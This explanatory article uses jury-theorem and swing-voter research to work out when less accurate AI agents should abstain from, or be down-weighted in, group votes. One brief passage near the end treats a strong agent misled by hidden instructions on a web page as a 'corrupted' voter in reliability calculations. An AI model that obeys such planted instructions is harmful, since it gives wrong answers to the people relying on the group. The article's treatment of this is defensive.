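# When less-informed AI agents should abstain from a group decision

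## How a less accurate voter can make a group worse

Developers often put the same question to several AI agents and combine the answers, because a group can be right more often than any of its members. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. But an agent can lower the group's accuracy by voting, even if it does better than chance.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change how likely another is to make one. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are right.

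| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three agents | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The stronger agent and exactly one weaker agent | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
| Both weaker agents, while the stronger one is wrong | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| **Majority right** | **0.792** |

The stronger agent alone would have been right 90% of the time, so letting the other two vote lowers the group's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. The two weaker agents change the outcome only when they agree with each other against the stronger one. They correct its mistake on 3.6% of questions and overrule its right answer on 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). Their votes therefore decide 18% of questions, and they make the group wrong on four out of five of those. This pattern is behind what economists call the swing voter's curse.

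The comparison is quicker with odds, which are an agent's accuracy divided by one minus its accuracy. The stronger agent has odds of 9 and each weaker agent has odds of 1.5. When independent agents agree, their odds multiply, so the weaker pair together has odds of 2.25, far short of 9. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give the general rule for three voters in *Are Two Better than One?*, using logarithms: a majority vote beats the best member if the log odds of any two members add up to more than the log odds of the third. If an agent at 0.9 votes with two equally accurate partners, the group has the same accuracy as that agent alone when each partner has odds of 3, or an accuracy of 0.75. Two partners at 0.8 would raise the group's accuracy to 0.928.

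The group's accuracy also depends on whether one or both of the weaker agents abstain. If only one does, the remaining two agents disagree on 42% of questions. Breaking those ties with a coin toss makes the group right 75% of the time, which is worse than when all three vote. If the stronger agent's answer breaks the ties instead, the group's accuracy returns to 90%. A designer who lets agents abstain therefore also has to choose a rule for breaking ties.

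Weaker voters can also hurt a group with more than one strong member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked through a group of two members with accuracy 0.9 and three with accuracy 0.6. Its majority is right 87.7% of the time, against 90% for either strong member alone, because majority rule gives every vote the same weight. The three weaker members do hold useful information. If the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the other three vote only to break a tie between them, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

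### Condorcet's jury theorem

The expectation that more voters are better goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out its assumptions:

- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
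- Voters choose independently of one another.
- All voters have the same accuracy.
- A simple majority decides.

If all voters are equally accurate, then as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% when each voter's accuracy is above 50% and falls towards zero when it is below 50%.

With three voters at 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five voters it is right 68.3% of the time. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by asking what two extra voters can change. They matter only if the existing group is split by a single vote. If the group is wrong by one vote, the newcomers rescue it when both are right; if the group is right by one vote, they spoil the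 result when both are wrong. With equal accuracy p, rescues outnumber spoiled decisions in the ratio p to 1 − p, here three to two. For a group of n = 2m + 1 voters, the gain from two more is

C(n, m) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^(m+1) × (2p − 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. At 0.6 the first extra pair adds 4.8 points and the next adds 3.5.

The opening case meets every one of Condorcet's assumptions except equal accuracy. That exception is enough to make adding weaker members spoil more decisions than it rescues, because the one strong agent they join is rarely wrong and leaves few mistakes to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes differences in accuracy as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Adding weaker members lowers average accuracy but also gives the majority more chances to outvote individual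 errors, and either effect can be larger.

As long as voters are independent and their average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed margin, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1 as the group grows, but it no longer rises steadily. The following figures, computed for independent voters, show how large the group must become to recover its accuracy when agents with accuracy 0.6 join one agent with accuracy 0.9.

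| Voters in the group | Majority right, all voters at 0.6 | Majority right, one voter at 0.9 and the rest at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 81.4% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| 31 | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| 33 | 87.9% | 90.1% |

The strong agent must be joined by 32 weaker agents before the group is more accurate than the strong agent alone. Few AI systems poll that many, and the calculation assumes that all 33 agents make their mistakes independently.

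A new member can make a group less accurate even when it is better than the group's average member. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, give the example of a group with accuracies of 0.5, 1 and 1, whose majority is never wrong. Adding a fourth member at 0.9, above the group's average of 0.83, lowers the group's accuracy to 97.5% because the vote can now tie. If everyone is at least as good as a coin toss, a newcomer is sure to help when it is more accurate than the existing majority. Under the same condition, Feld and Grofman prove that a majority is at least as accurate as its average member. In the opening case, the vote beats the average of 70%, so a designer who doesn't know which of the three agents is the strong one should prefer the vote to picking an agent at random. Only a designer who can tell the agents apart can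 avoid losing the 10.8 points.

### Votes among language models

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply the theorem to panels of AI advisers and caution that real advisers are rarely independent or equally accurate. Tests of language models support this. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) put 3,076 medical questions to twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. A majority vote of all twelve was right on 88.0% of questions and the best single model on 88.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A vote of the six smaller models was right on 85.1%, while the best of those six was right on 86.8%. Even the best committee, a group of four models chosen after the results were known, beat the best single model by only 1.1 points and cost about three times as much to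 run.

The shortfall was larger in a test of Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. Individual accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the majority vote scored 84.3%, six points below the best model. Unequal accuracy alone cannot explain this, because fifteen independent voters with those accuracies would produce a correct majority more than 98% of the time. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak agents that make the same mistakes can outvote a strong one far more often than they could if their errors were independent.

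Such comparisons somewhat overstate the best model's advantage, because the researchers identify it on the same questions they use to score the vote. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) checks this in groups of three models. A majority vote beat the best member in about 10% of groups under the usual scoring. The share rose to about 19%, still a minority, when the best member was the one that had done best on a separate half of the questions.

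Voting works better when the voters are similarly accurate. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers sorted speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. All three ran on the same underlying model, which helps explain why the majority beat the best classifier by only one point. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

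### Where an agent can stay silent

Four arrangements for combining agents recur in practice, and silence takes a different form in each.

In an **ensemble**, several models, or several samples from one model, answer separately, and a fixed rule picks the result. In self-consistency, for example, one model works through a question many times and the most common final answer wins. An agent abstains if its answer isn't counted. This kind of voting suits questions with few possible answers, because open-ended answers such as essays seldom match.

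In a committee of models, different models examine the same item and each returns a verdict, for example on whether another model's response is acceptable. The committee then counts the verdicts. A member can abstain on one case and vote on the next, as a judge can recuse herself from a single case.

In a **mixture of agents**, some models write drafts and another model merges them into one answer. An agent can abstain by submitting no draft, or the designer can remove its draft before the merge. Condorcet's arithmetic does not apply directly, because the merging model may follow one good draft over several bad ones or be misled by a single bad one.

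In multi-agent debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, sometimes over several rounds, before a vote or a judge decides the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes deliberation, in which members form and revise their judgments, from aggregation, in which a rule turns those judgments into a decision. An agent can stay silent in either stage. For example, an agent that has a useful document but reasons poorly might share the document and then not vote.

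### Three meanings of "less informed"

In the opening case, each agent had a single accuracy figure. In practice, an agent can know less than its peers in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of abstention.

If an agent is less accurate across everything the group handles, the designer can simply leave it out. The Colombian results are encouraging for this approach, because Manrique and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed largely the same from one area of law to another.

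An agent may instead be less accurate on the kind of question being asked. The medical results show how much this can differ from general accuracy. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, scored 94.4% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 67.5%. On questions about whether a study's abstract supports its hypothesis, they scored 76.0% and 77.8%, too close to tell which is more accurate. These scores would not justify making the small model abstain on the second kind of question. General accuracy is an average over kinds of question, weighted by how often each comes up, so it changes with the mix of questions even if the agent stays the same.

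Finally, an agent may lack the evidence for this one question. Two of the hardest items in the Colombian test concerned a particular administrative resolution that the prompt did not include, so none of the fifteen models had the text. Together they gave one correct answer across both items. In a working system, one agent may have retrieved the document while the others have not, and an agent that is right 90% of the time may then know less than one that is right 60% of the time. A record of past accuracy will not show this, so the abstaining agent, or whoever decides for it, has to judge confidence on the question at hand.

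### Abstention and group refusal

An agent abstains when it withholds its vote and the group still decides. This differs from group refusal, in which the group gives no answer or passes the question to a person. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models agents that learn from feedback how reliable they are. Those without enough confidence in their own reliability abstain, and the remaining votes decide. Karge suggests an accuracy of 0.5 as a natural threshold for two-option questions. Both weaker agents in the opening case are above that threshold, so they would vote even after learning their own accuracy, and the group would still lose the 10.8 points.

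Abstention by some agents can change the group's answer, whereas refusal by the group leaves the question unanswered. If the two weaker agents in the same example abstain, the group answers every question and is right on 90% of them. If all three vote and the group refuses to answer unless they are unanimous, it answers only 34% of questions and is right on 95.3% of those. Someone else must then deal with the other 66%.

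Disagreement is also a weak reason for a large group to refuse to answer. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest about 61% of the time, although the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. A system that passed every such split to a person would hand over most of its questions and prevent almost no errors. A group can also refuse without being designed to, because if every agent abstains, there are no votes to count.

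## Why a rational voter abstains, and whether people do

A designer who knows the accuracies in the opening case can remove the two weaker agents. A weaker agent can also work out for itself that it should abstain, by asking when its vote matters. Economists call a vote pivotal if it changes the group's decision. A voter who wants the group to be right needs to consider only the cases in which its vote is pivotal.

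Suppose the agent with accuracy 0.9 is the only one voting, and an agent with accuracy 0.6 is deciding whether to join it. The second vote matters only if the two disagree, when it produces a tie and a coin toss decides. The weaker agent is right and the stronger one wrong on 6% of questions (0.1 × 0.6), while the reverse happens on 36% (0.9 × 0.4). So when its vote matters, the weaker agent is right only one time in seven, even though it is right 60% of the time overall.

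### The swing voter's curse

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) named this problem in *The Swing Voter's Curse* and used it to explain why people abstain. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Nearly a million people were already in the voting booth and left that item blank, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that people abstain because voting takes time and effort. Fatigue doesn't explain it either, because constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot.

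Their explanation borrows from auction theory. When several companies bid for an oil lease, each estimates its value. If they all bid their estimates, the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. A careful bidder considers what winning would imply about the other companies' estimates, and bids less. Similarly, a careful voter considers how the others must have voted for her vote to change the result.

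In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters believe there is a 90% chance that the cost is high.

If all uninformed voters vote for the status quo, each would do better to switch to the alternative. The only votes for the alternative then come from informed voters, who cast them only when the cost is low. An uninformed vote can be pivotal only if there are some votes for the alternative, so it matters only when the status quo is the wrong choice. If all uninformed voters voted for the alternative instead, each would want to switch back to the status quo.

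Abstaining solves the problem. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter and the extra vote goes against hers. An uninformed vote for the status quo would then force a coin toss whenever the cost is low. The cost is low 10% of the time and the coin toss picks the wrong option half the time, so the group would be wrong 5% of the time instead of never. The uninformed voter should therefore abstain, even though she is 90% sure which option is better.

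The full model adds partisans, who vote for their own candidate whatever the facts. The other voters are independents, who want whichever candidate suits the true state of the world. Some independents know the state, and the rest, who are uninformed, know only how likely each state is. The number of voters is uncertain. By Proposition 1, an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and the other is strictly better off abstaining. This applies when all uninformed independents follow the same strategy and nobody chooses an action that is always worse than another.

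An uninformed voter's reason to abstain is easiest to see when partisan and uninformed votes are evenly balanced. A vote can matter when the other votes are tied, or when one candidate trails by a single vote. If the gains from voting for each candidate are added together, the ties cancel out, because breaking a tie the right way does exactly as much good as breaking it the wrong way does harm. That leaves the cases in which an extra vote lets a trailing candidate draw level. Since informed voters always back the right candidate, the one trailing by a vote is more likely to be the wrong one. The sum is therefore negative, and if the two gains are equal, both are negative.

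In a comment on the paper, Fey and Kim (2000) corrected an error in the published proof. The proof assumed that the right candidate always attracts more votes than the wrong one, which can fail if the wrong candidate has many partisans. Fey and Kim instead proved the proposition from the fact that each candidate attracts more votes when it is the right choice than when it is the wrong one. They found that the paper's other results still held, including that large elections almost always choose the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen, although many uninformed voters abstain.

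The informed voters in this model are never wrong, so a voter with no information of her own can add little to the decision. AI agents are all fallible, and a weaker one usually has some useful information, so the question for them is how much weaker an agent must be before it should abstain.

### The squared-odds rule

Take a panel with an odd number of members, n = 2m + 1. They all have accuracy p and make their errors independently. Two more voters then join, each with accuracy q. As in the proof of Condorcet's theorem, they matter only if the panel is split by a single vote. The panel is right by one vote with probability

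C(n, m) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^m,

and wrong by one vote with probability

C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(m+1).

The newcomers are both right, and rescue a wrong decision, with probability q². They are both wrong, and spoil a right one, with probability (1 − q)². Subtracting spoiled decisions from rescued ones gives the change in the group's accuracy:

C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^m × [(1 − p)q² − p(1 − q)²].

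This is positive if

(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

In words, the square of the newcomer's odds of being right must exceed an existing member's odds. For a panel of one, this is the comparison that the weaker pair failed in the opening case. *Let the Experts Decide?* (Morton and Tyran, 2008) derives the same rule, in rearranged form, for one expert and two less informed voters: q² / (1 − 2q(1 − q)) > p.

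The number of existing members affects the size of the gain or loss but not the cut-off. Adding two voters at 0.6 to a single agent at 0.8 lowers accuracy from 80% to 74.4%. Adding them to five agents at 0.8 lowers it only from 94.2% to 92.8%, because a panel of five is less often decided by one vote. Two voters at 0.7 would help in both cases, since the cut-off for a panel at 0.8 is 0.67.

The rule applies to two newcomers at a time, but a larger block can help even when a pair would not. Adding two agents with 72% accuracy to one with 90% accuracy lowers the group's accuracy to 88.1%, while adding four raises it to 90.6%. A designer who tests candidates in pairs and stops at the first failure could miss this improvement.

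Existing members often differ in accuracy. The designer must then replace p / (1 − p) with the odds that the panel is right when it decides by one vote. The designer can estimate these odds using only the test questions that the panel decided by one vote. If the panel was right on 70 of 100 such questions, the odds are 2.33, and two independent newcomers would each need an accuracy above 0.60. The designer should not use the panel's accuracy on all questions, because the newcomers cannot change a decision made by a wide margin.

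### One extra voter

The calculation changes if only one voter joins. Suppose the number of existing members is odd. A single newcomer can't overturn their decision but can turn a one-vote majority into a tie. If a coin then decides, the newcomer gains half a decision when it is right and the panel is wrong by one vote, and loses half a decision in the opposite case. The gain is in proportion to

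(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p,

so the newcomer helps only if it is more accurate than the existing members.

If the number of existing members is even, a newcomer's vote changes the outcome only when the others are tied. Without that vote, a coin flip would break the tie and be right half the time, so any newcomer with an accuracy above 0.5 does better, however accurate the others are.

| Accuracy of existing members | Cut-off for one voter joining an odd number | Cut-off for each of two voters joining an odd number | Cut-off for one voter joining an even number |
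|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

An agent with accuracy 0.75 should therefore abstain if it alone would join three agents at 0.8. It should vote if there are four agents at 0.8, or if another agent at 0.75 joins at the same time. A fixed participation threshold can't get all of these cases right, so a designer needs to know how many other agents will vote. The one-voter cut-offs apply only if a coin flip breaks ties.

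Agents that decide separately can also remain in the worse of two voting patterns, even though every member wants the right answer and reasons correctly about its own vote. In the opening case, the group does worse with one weaker agent voting than with both or neither. If both vote, neither gains by withdrawing alone, and if both abstain, neither gains by joining alone. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no voter can improve the result by changing only its own choice. Morton and Tyran show that a group of one expert and two equally accurate, less informed voters always has these two equilibria. The squared-odds rule determines which is better. A designer can avoid the worse one by deciding for both agents at once.

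### Thresholds in large groups

In a large group, a voter may not know how many others will vote or how accurate each of them is. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models this situation. Each member has an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. She knows her own accuracy and how accuracy is distributed in the group, but not the accuracy of any other member. The size of the group is random. There are two options, equally likely to be correct, and everyone wants the correct one. Voting is free, and a coin flip breaks ties.

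A right vote changes the result if the others are tied and the coin would have picked the wrong option. It also does so if the correct option trails by one vote and then wins the coin toss. Call the total probability of these events R:

R = ½ × Pr(tie) + ½ × Pr(correct option one vote behind).

Similarly, a wrong vote changes the result with probability W:

W = ½ × Pr(tie) + ½ × Pr(correct option one vote ahead).

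A member with accuracy q raises the group's chance of being right by qR and lowers it by (1 − q)W. She should vote if q is above the threshold

T = W / (R + W).

Since the others are more often right than wrong, the correct option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. W is therefore larger than R, and T is above 0.5. Some members should abstain even though they all have some useful information.

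The threshold depends on who else votes, and who else votes depends on the threshold. In equilibrium, the members above T are exactly those whose voting makes T the right threshold. McMurray shows that in a very large group this happens when

E(q | q at least T) = T² / (T² + (1 − T)²),

where the left side is the average accuracy of those who vote. If E stands for that average, the equation becomes

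E / (1 − E) = (T / (1 − T))².

This is the squared-odds rule with the average voter in place of the existing panel member. Only one voter is deciding, but she doesn't know whether the number of other votes is odd or even. If she knew it was odd, she would need the average voter's odds; if even, odds of 1 would be enough. The large-group threshold is the geometric mean of those two odds, which is the square root of the average voter's odds.

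If accuracy is spread uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the threshold is about 0.71 and 59% of the group votes. Those who vote have an average accuracy of 0.85. The threshold is below the whole group's average accuracy of 0.75, so some members who are worse than average should still vote. In another of McMurray's examples, high accuracy is rare, and the threshold falls to about 0.64 with 52% voting. If nobody is more accurate than 0.51, the threshold can be as low as 0.503.

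In McMurray's model, the accuracy above which a voter should vote rises as the group grows, but it levels off before it reaches the top of the range. A moderately accurate voter therefore should not always abstain, even when the group contains many better ones. Both the expected margin of victory and its variance grow with the group, so a result one vote short of a tie and a result one vote past it remain comparably likely. A close result in a large group also means that many of the better voters must have been wrong.

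Some fallible members should vote even when others are infallible. Suppose infallible members make up 20% of a large group, and the accuracy of the rest is uniform between 0.5 and 1. The large-group condition then gives an accuracy threshold of 0.79, so about 42% of the fallible members should vote. McMurray gives a threshold of 0.75 for this case because his calculation keeps infallible members at 20% of voters, although their share rises when others abstain.

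If the members who already vote become more accurate, the accuracy threshold for voting rises and fewer people should vote. Improving the least accurate members makes no difference unless they improve enough to cross the threshold. Turnout should be higher in groups whose members are similar in accuracy, and if all are equally accurate, everyone should vote. A threshold set for one group of AI agents may therefore be too low after the designer upgrades the best of them.

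### Why the best turnout is also an equilibrium

McMurray proves that the threshold that gives the group its best chance of being right is also an equilibrium. Everyone has the same goal, so if any member could improve the result by changing her behavior, the original arrangement wasn't the best one. More votes reduce the effect of chance but lower the average quality of a vote, and the best threshold balances the two. Making everyone vote would be a mistake even though every vote carries information, because a majority vote counts a guess as much as expert knowledge. When people can abstain, those who vote are the ones with reason to trust their answers.

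This result helps a designer because the agents don't have to calculate when they are pivotal. The designer can find the threshold that makes the group most accurate and apply it to every agent, and an agent with the same goal would have no reason to deviate from it. But in small groups with known accuracies, such as the opening case, everyone voting can be an equilibrium even when the group would be more accurate if some members abstained.

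McMurray also considers members who want different outcomes. Suppose each member prefers the generally better option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Two members then want the same outcome 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Fewer members abstain, because a better-informed stranger may use her knowledge to pursue a different outcome, but some still do as long as preferences lean the same way. Overconfidence also reduces abstention. If people overrate their own accuracy and know that others do the same, more of them vote than should.

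### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that voters think about unlikely events, and many political scientists doubted that people do so. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) reports the first laboratory test of the theory. In seven-member committees with a shared goal, most uninformed participants abstained, although voting was free. When the committee also contained partisans for one option, uninformed participants tended to vote for the other, to cancel out the partisan votes. This is the best strategy under the theory, because it leaves the decision to the informed.

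The same researchers, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, repeated the test with larger groups in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007). In each group, 17 or 21 students shared a goal, and each had a 25% chance of learning the right answer. The others knew only the starting odds, which were either even or 5 to 4 in favor of one option. With no partisans, 83% to 88% of the uninformed abstained, compared with a predicted 100%. The group chose correctly in every election with even starting odds and in 98% of those with 5 to 4 odds.

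Partisans made the task much harder. When 12 partisans voted for one side, between 48% and 76% of uninformed participants voted for the other. The groups chose correctly in only 39% of elections with even starting odds and in 69% of the others, although the theory predicted at least 84%. Uninformed participants were right to vote against the partisans, but they did not offset the partisan votes precisely enough to make the groups reliable.

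These experiments test an easy case, since the informed voters are always right and the uninformed know nothing useful. Morton and Tyran tested a more realistic choice. They put 141 participants in groups of three and asked each group to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint and knew how reliable everyone's hints were. Members could vote for either box or abstain. All three gained 30 points if the group was right and lost 70 if it was wrong. The groups stayed together for many rounds, so members could learn what the others would do.

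| Accuracies in the group | Group right if all vote | Group right if the less informed abstain | Less informed who abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 91% | 83% | 32% |

In the first group, the less informed members should abstain because their squared odds, 3.4, are lower than the expert's odds of 9. Almost all of them did. In the second group, their squared odds are 14.2 and the expert's odds are 4.9, so both should vote, but they abstained 42% of the time. The third group has two experts and one less informed member, whose vote matters only when the experts disagree. Abstaining would then leave the decision to a coin toss, so a member with accuracy 0.79 should vote, but that member abstained nearly a third of the time.

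Participants seem to have responded more to their rank in the group than to the quality of their own hints. When all three members had an accuracy of 0.79, only 6% of choices were abstentions. Participants with the same accuracy abstained far more often when someone else had 0.83. Of the 72 participants who faced both the first and second kinds of group, half abstained in the first and voted in the second, as they should. Another 47% mostly abstained in both, which Morton and Tyran call a norm of letting the experts decide. *Let the experts decide?* (Morton and Tyran, 2011), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

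Some participants may have abstained because they expected the other less informed member to do so. *Corruption in Committees* (Morton and Tyran, 2014) gives the figures needed to check this. In the first kind of group, abstaining is the better choice if the other less informed member abstains more than 31% of the time. In the second kind, the threshold is 82%, but the actual rate was 42%, so the typical participant should have voted even allowing for the chance that the other would abstain. If only one of the two abstains in the second kind of group, the group is right 81% of the time, which is worse than if both abstain.

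A designer could easily build the same mistake into an AI system. An instruction such as "abstain if another agent knows more than you" would make both agents with 79% accuracy abstain because of a four-point difference, and the group's accuracy would fall from 90% to 83%. The instruction should account for how large the difference is and how many agents are voting.

It is less clear how well people handle pivotal reasoning. Someone who abstained out of habit whenever a known expert was voting would look rational in the first kind of group without calculating anything. McMurray mentions an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which participants failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. The laboratory results are good evidence that people will give up a free vote to someone who knows more, but weaker evidence that they can tell when they should.

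### When the expert may have other aims

All of this assumes that the expert wants what the others want. In Morton and Tyran's later experiment, with 162 new participants in groups of three, the expert could be corrupt. A corrupt expert had to vote for a randomly chosen box and earned points only if the group picked that box. The others knew how likely the expert was to be corrupt, but not whether the expert actually was. Each group first played 30 rounds with an honest expert, then 30 in which the expert was corrupt with either 10% or 35% probability. The figures below come from the last 15 rounds of each stage.

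| Accuracies of expert and others | Chance of corruption in second stage | Less informed who abstained, first and second stage | Group right, first and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 10% | 96%, 99% | 89%, 87% |
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 35% | 87%, 75% | 86%, 75% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 10% | 57%, 47% | 78%, 85% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 35% | 26%, 18% | 85%, 84% |

The squared-odds rule gives the right policy here too. A corrupt expert's vote has nothing to do with the truth, so it is right half the time. An expert with accuracy 0.9 who is corrupt 10% of the time has an overall accuracy of 0.86 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). That gives odds of 6.1, still well above the combined odds of 3.4 for two members with accuracy 0.65, so those members should abstain. At a 35% chance of corruption, the expert's accuracy falls to 0.76 and the odds to 3.2. The other two should then vote, although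 this raises the group's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most participants kept abstaining in that last case, which lowered the group's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, mostly because of the corrupt experts themselves, and would have been only about 77% if everyone had voted.

In the groups with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.79, the less informed members had been abstaining too often, and a 10% risk that the expert was corrupt made some of them vote. Group accuracy rose from 78% to 85%, so a slightly less trustworthy expert may have improved the groups' decisions, though the difference was not statistically significant and came from only eight groups. With two experts who might each be corrupt, the less informed member also abstained less, 36% of the time instead of 53%, but group accuracy fell from 85% to 73%.

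A strong AI agent can fail in a similar way, for example by following hidden instructions on a web page. The designer should base the other agents' threshold on how often the strong agent's vote is right in actual use, including when it has been misled. If an attacker knows the right answer and makes the agent vote against it whenever it is corrupted, a 35% chance of corruption would reduce its accuracy from 0.9 to 0.59, and the two agents at 0.65 should clearly vote.

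### Abstaining because voting is costly

People also abstain because voting has a cost. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies voters who compare that cost with their chance of changing the result. In the standard version, a person votes if the cost is no more than the chance of changing the result multiplied by the benefit of winning, plus any satisfaction from doing a civic duty.

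As a group grows, the chance that one vote decides the result shrinks towards zero, until only people who lose nothing by voting still vote. The option with more of these supporters wins, even if most of the population prefers the other one. Condorcet's conclusion that large groups choose well can therefore fail, even though everyone who votes does so sincerely. Meir and Ghalme also consider voters who believe they have some influence whenever a race looks close, however many people vote. Turnout can then stay high, but the result tends towards a near tie, and under some conditions the less popular option is as likely to win as the more popular one.

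The swing voter's curse does not depend on how small the chance of being pivotal is. In McMurray's model, a voter compares W with R, and halving both leaves her threshold unchanged. She abstains because her vote is more likely to do harm than good. By contrast, a voter who stays home to save time might have cast a vote that helped.

Designers of AI systems face both reasons for leaving an agent out, because every answer takes money and time. If all agents have an accuracy of 0.6 and make independent errors, going from 31 agents to 33 raises the group's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. A designer may reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth paying for. The designer should reconsider if the price of running the agents falls, but an agent below the accuracy threshold should abstain even if it costs nothing to run.

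## Choosing between silence, weighted votes and delegation

Abstaining gives an agent's vote a weight of zero instead of one. A designer can also give a less accurate agent's vote a weight in between, or the agent can delegate its vote to a better-informed agent. Both alternatives can work better than abstention, but often by very little, and each can fail in ways that abstention does not.

### The best weights for independent voters

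Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how a group with a shared goal should combine its members' votes when their abilities differ. Shapley and Grofman reached the same rule independently, and later learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. The rule applies when there are two equally likely options, errors are independent and the designer knows each voter's accuracy p. Each vote should then have the weight

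w = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent with accuracy p votes for option A. It does so with probability p if A is correct and with probability 1 − p if B is correct, so its vote multiplies the odds in favor of A by p / (1 − p). A vote for B divides them by the same kind of factor. The odds start out even, and because errors are independent, the factors multiply:

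odds in favor of A = (product of the odds of A's voters) / (product of the odds of B's voters).

The group should choose A if the result is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the comparison becomes a weighted vote. No other rule that uses the same votes can be right more often, because this one always picks the more likely option.

With natural logarithms, an agent with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and an agent with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. The weight is zero only at 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, so the agent's vote counts as evidence for the other option. Because an agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, the designer can keep it when other agents join or leave. The squared-odds rule for abstention, by contrast, gives a different answer for each group.

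Abstention is therefore a crude kind of weighting that allows only zero and one. The question is how much accuracy the crudeness costs.

### When weighting is worth the trouble

In small groups with one strong agent, the weaker agents can often abstain without making the group less accurate. An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Five agents that are each right 60% of the time have combined odds of 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵) when they all agree, which is too low to overrule the strong agent. Six that all agree have odds of 11.4 to 1, which is enough. With five or fewer weak agents, the best weighted vote therefore always matches the strong agent's vote, as if the others had abstained.

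| Agents at 0.6 joining one at 0.9 | Equal vote | Weak agents abstain | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 79.3% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.9% |

With six weak agents, weighting adds only 0.1 points over silence because all six must oppose the strong agent to change the result. That happens on 0.8% of questions, and the six are right on only 56% of those. With four weak agents, silence gains 11.4 points over an equal vote. Weighting adds nothing more because the four weak agents can never change the result, so collecting their answers is wasted effort.

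Weights help more when the strong agents can disagree with each other, as in Shapley and Grofman's group of two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. Silencing all three weaker members gives the group 90% accuracy, while the best weights give 92.7%. Silencing only two of them achieves most of that gain, with 91.8% accuracy, because the third breaks ties between the strong pair.

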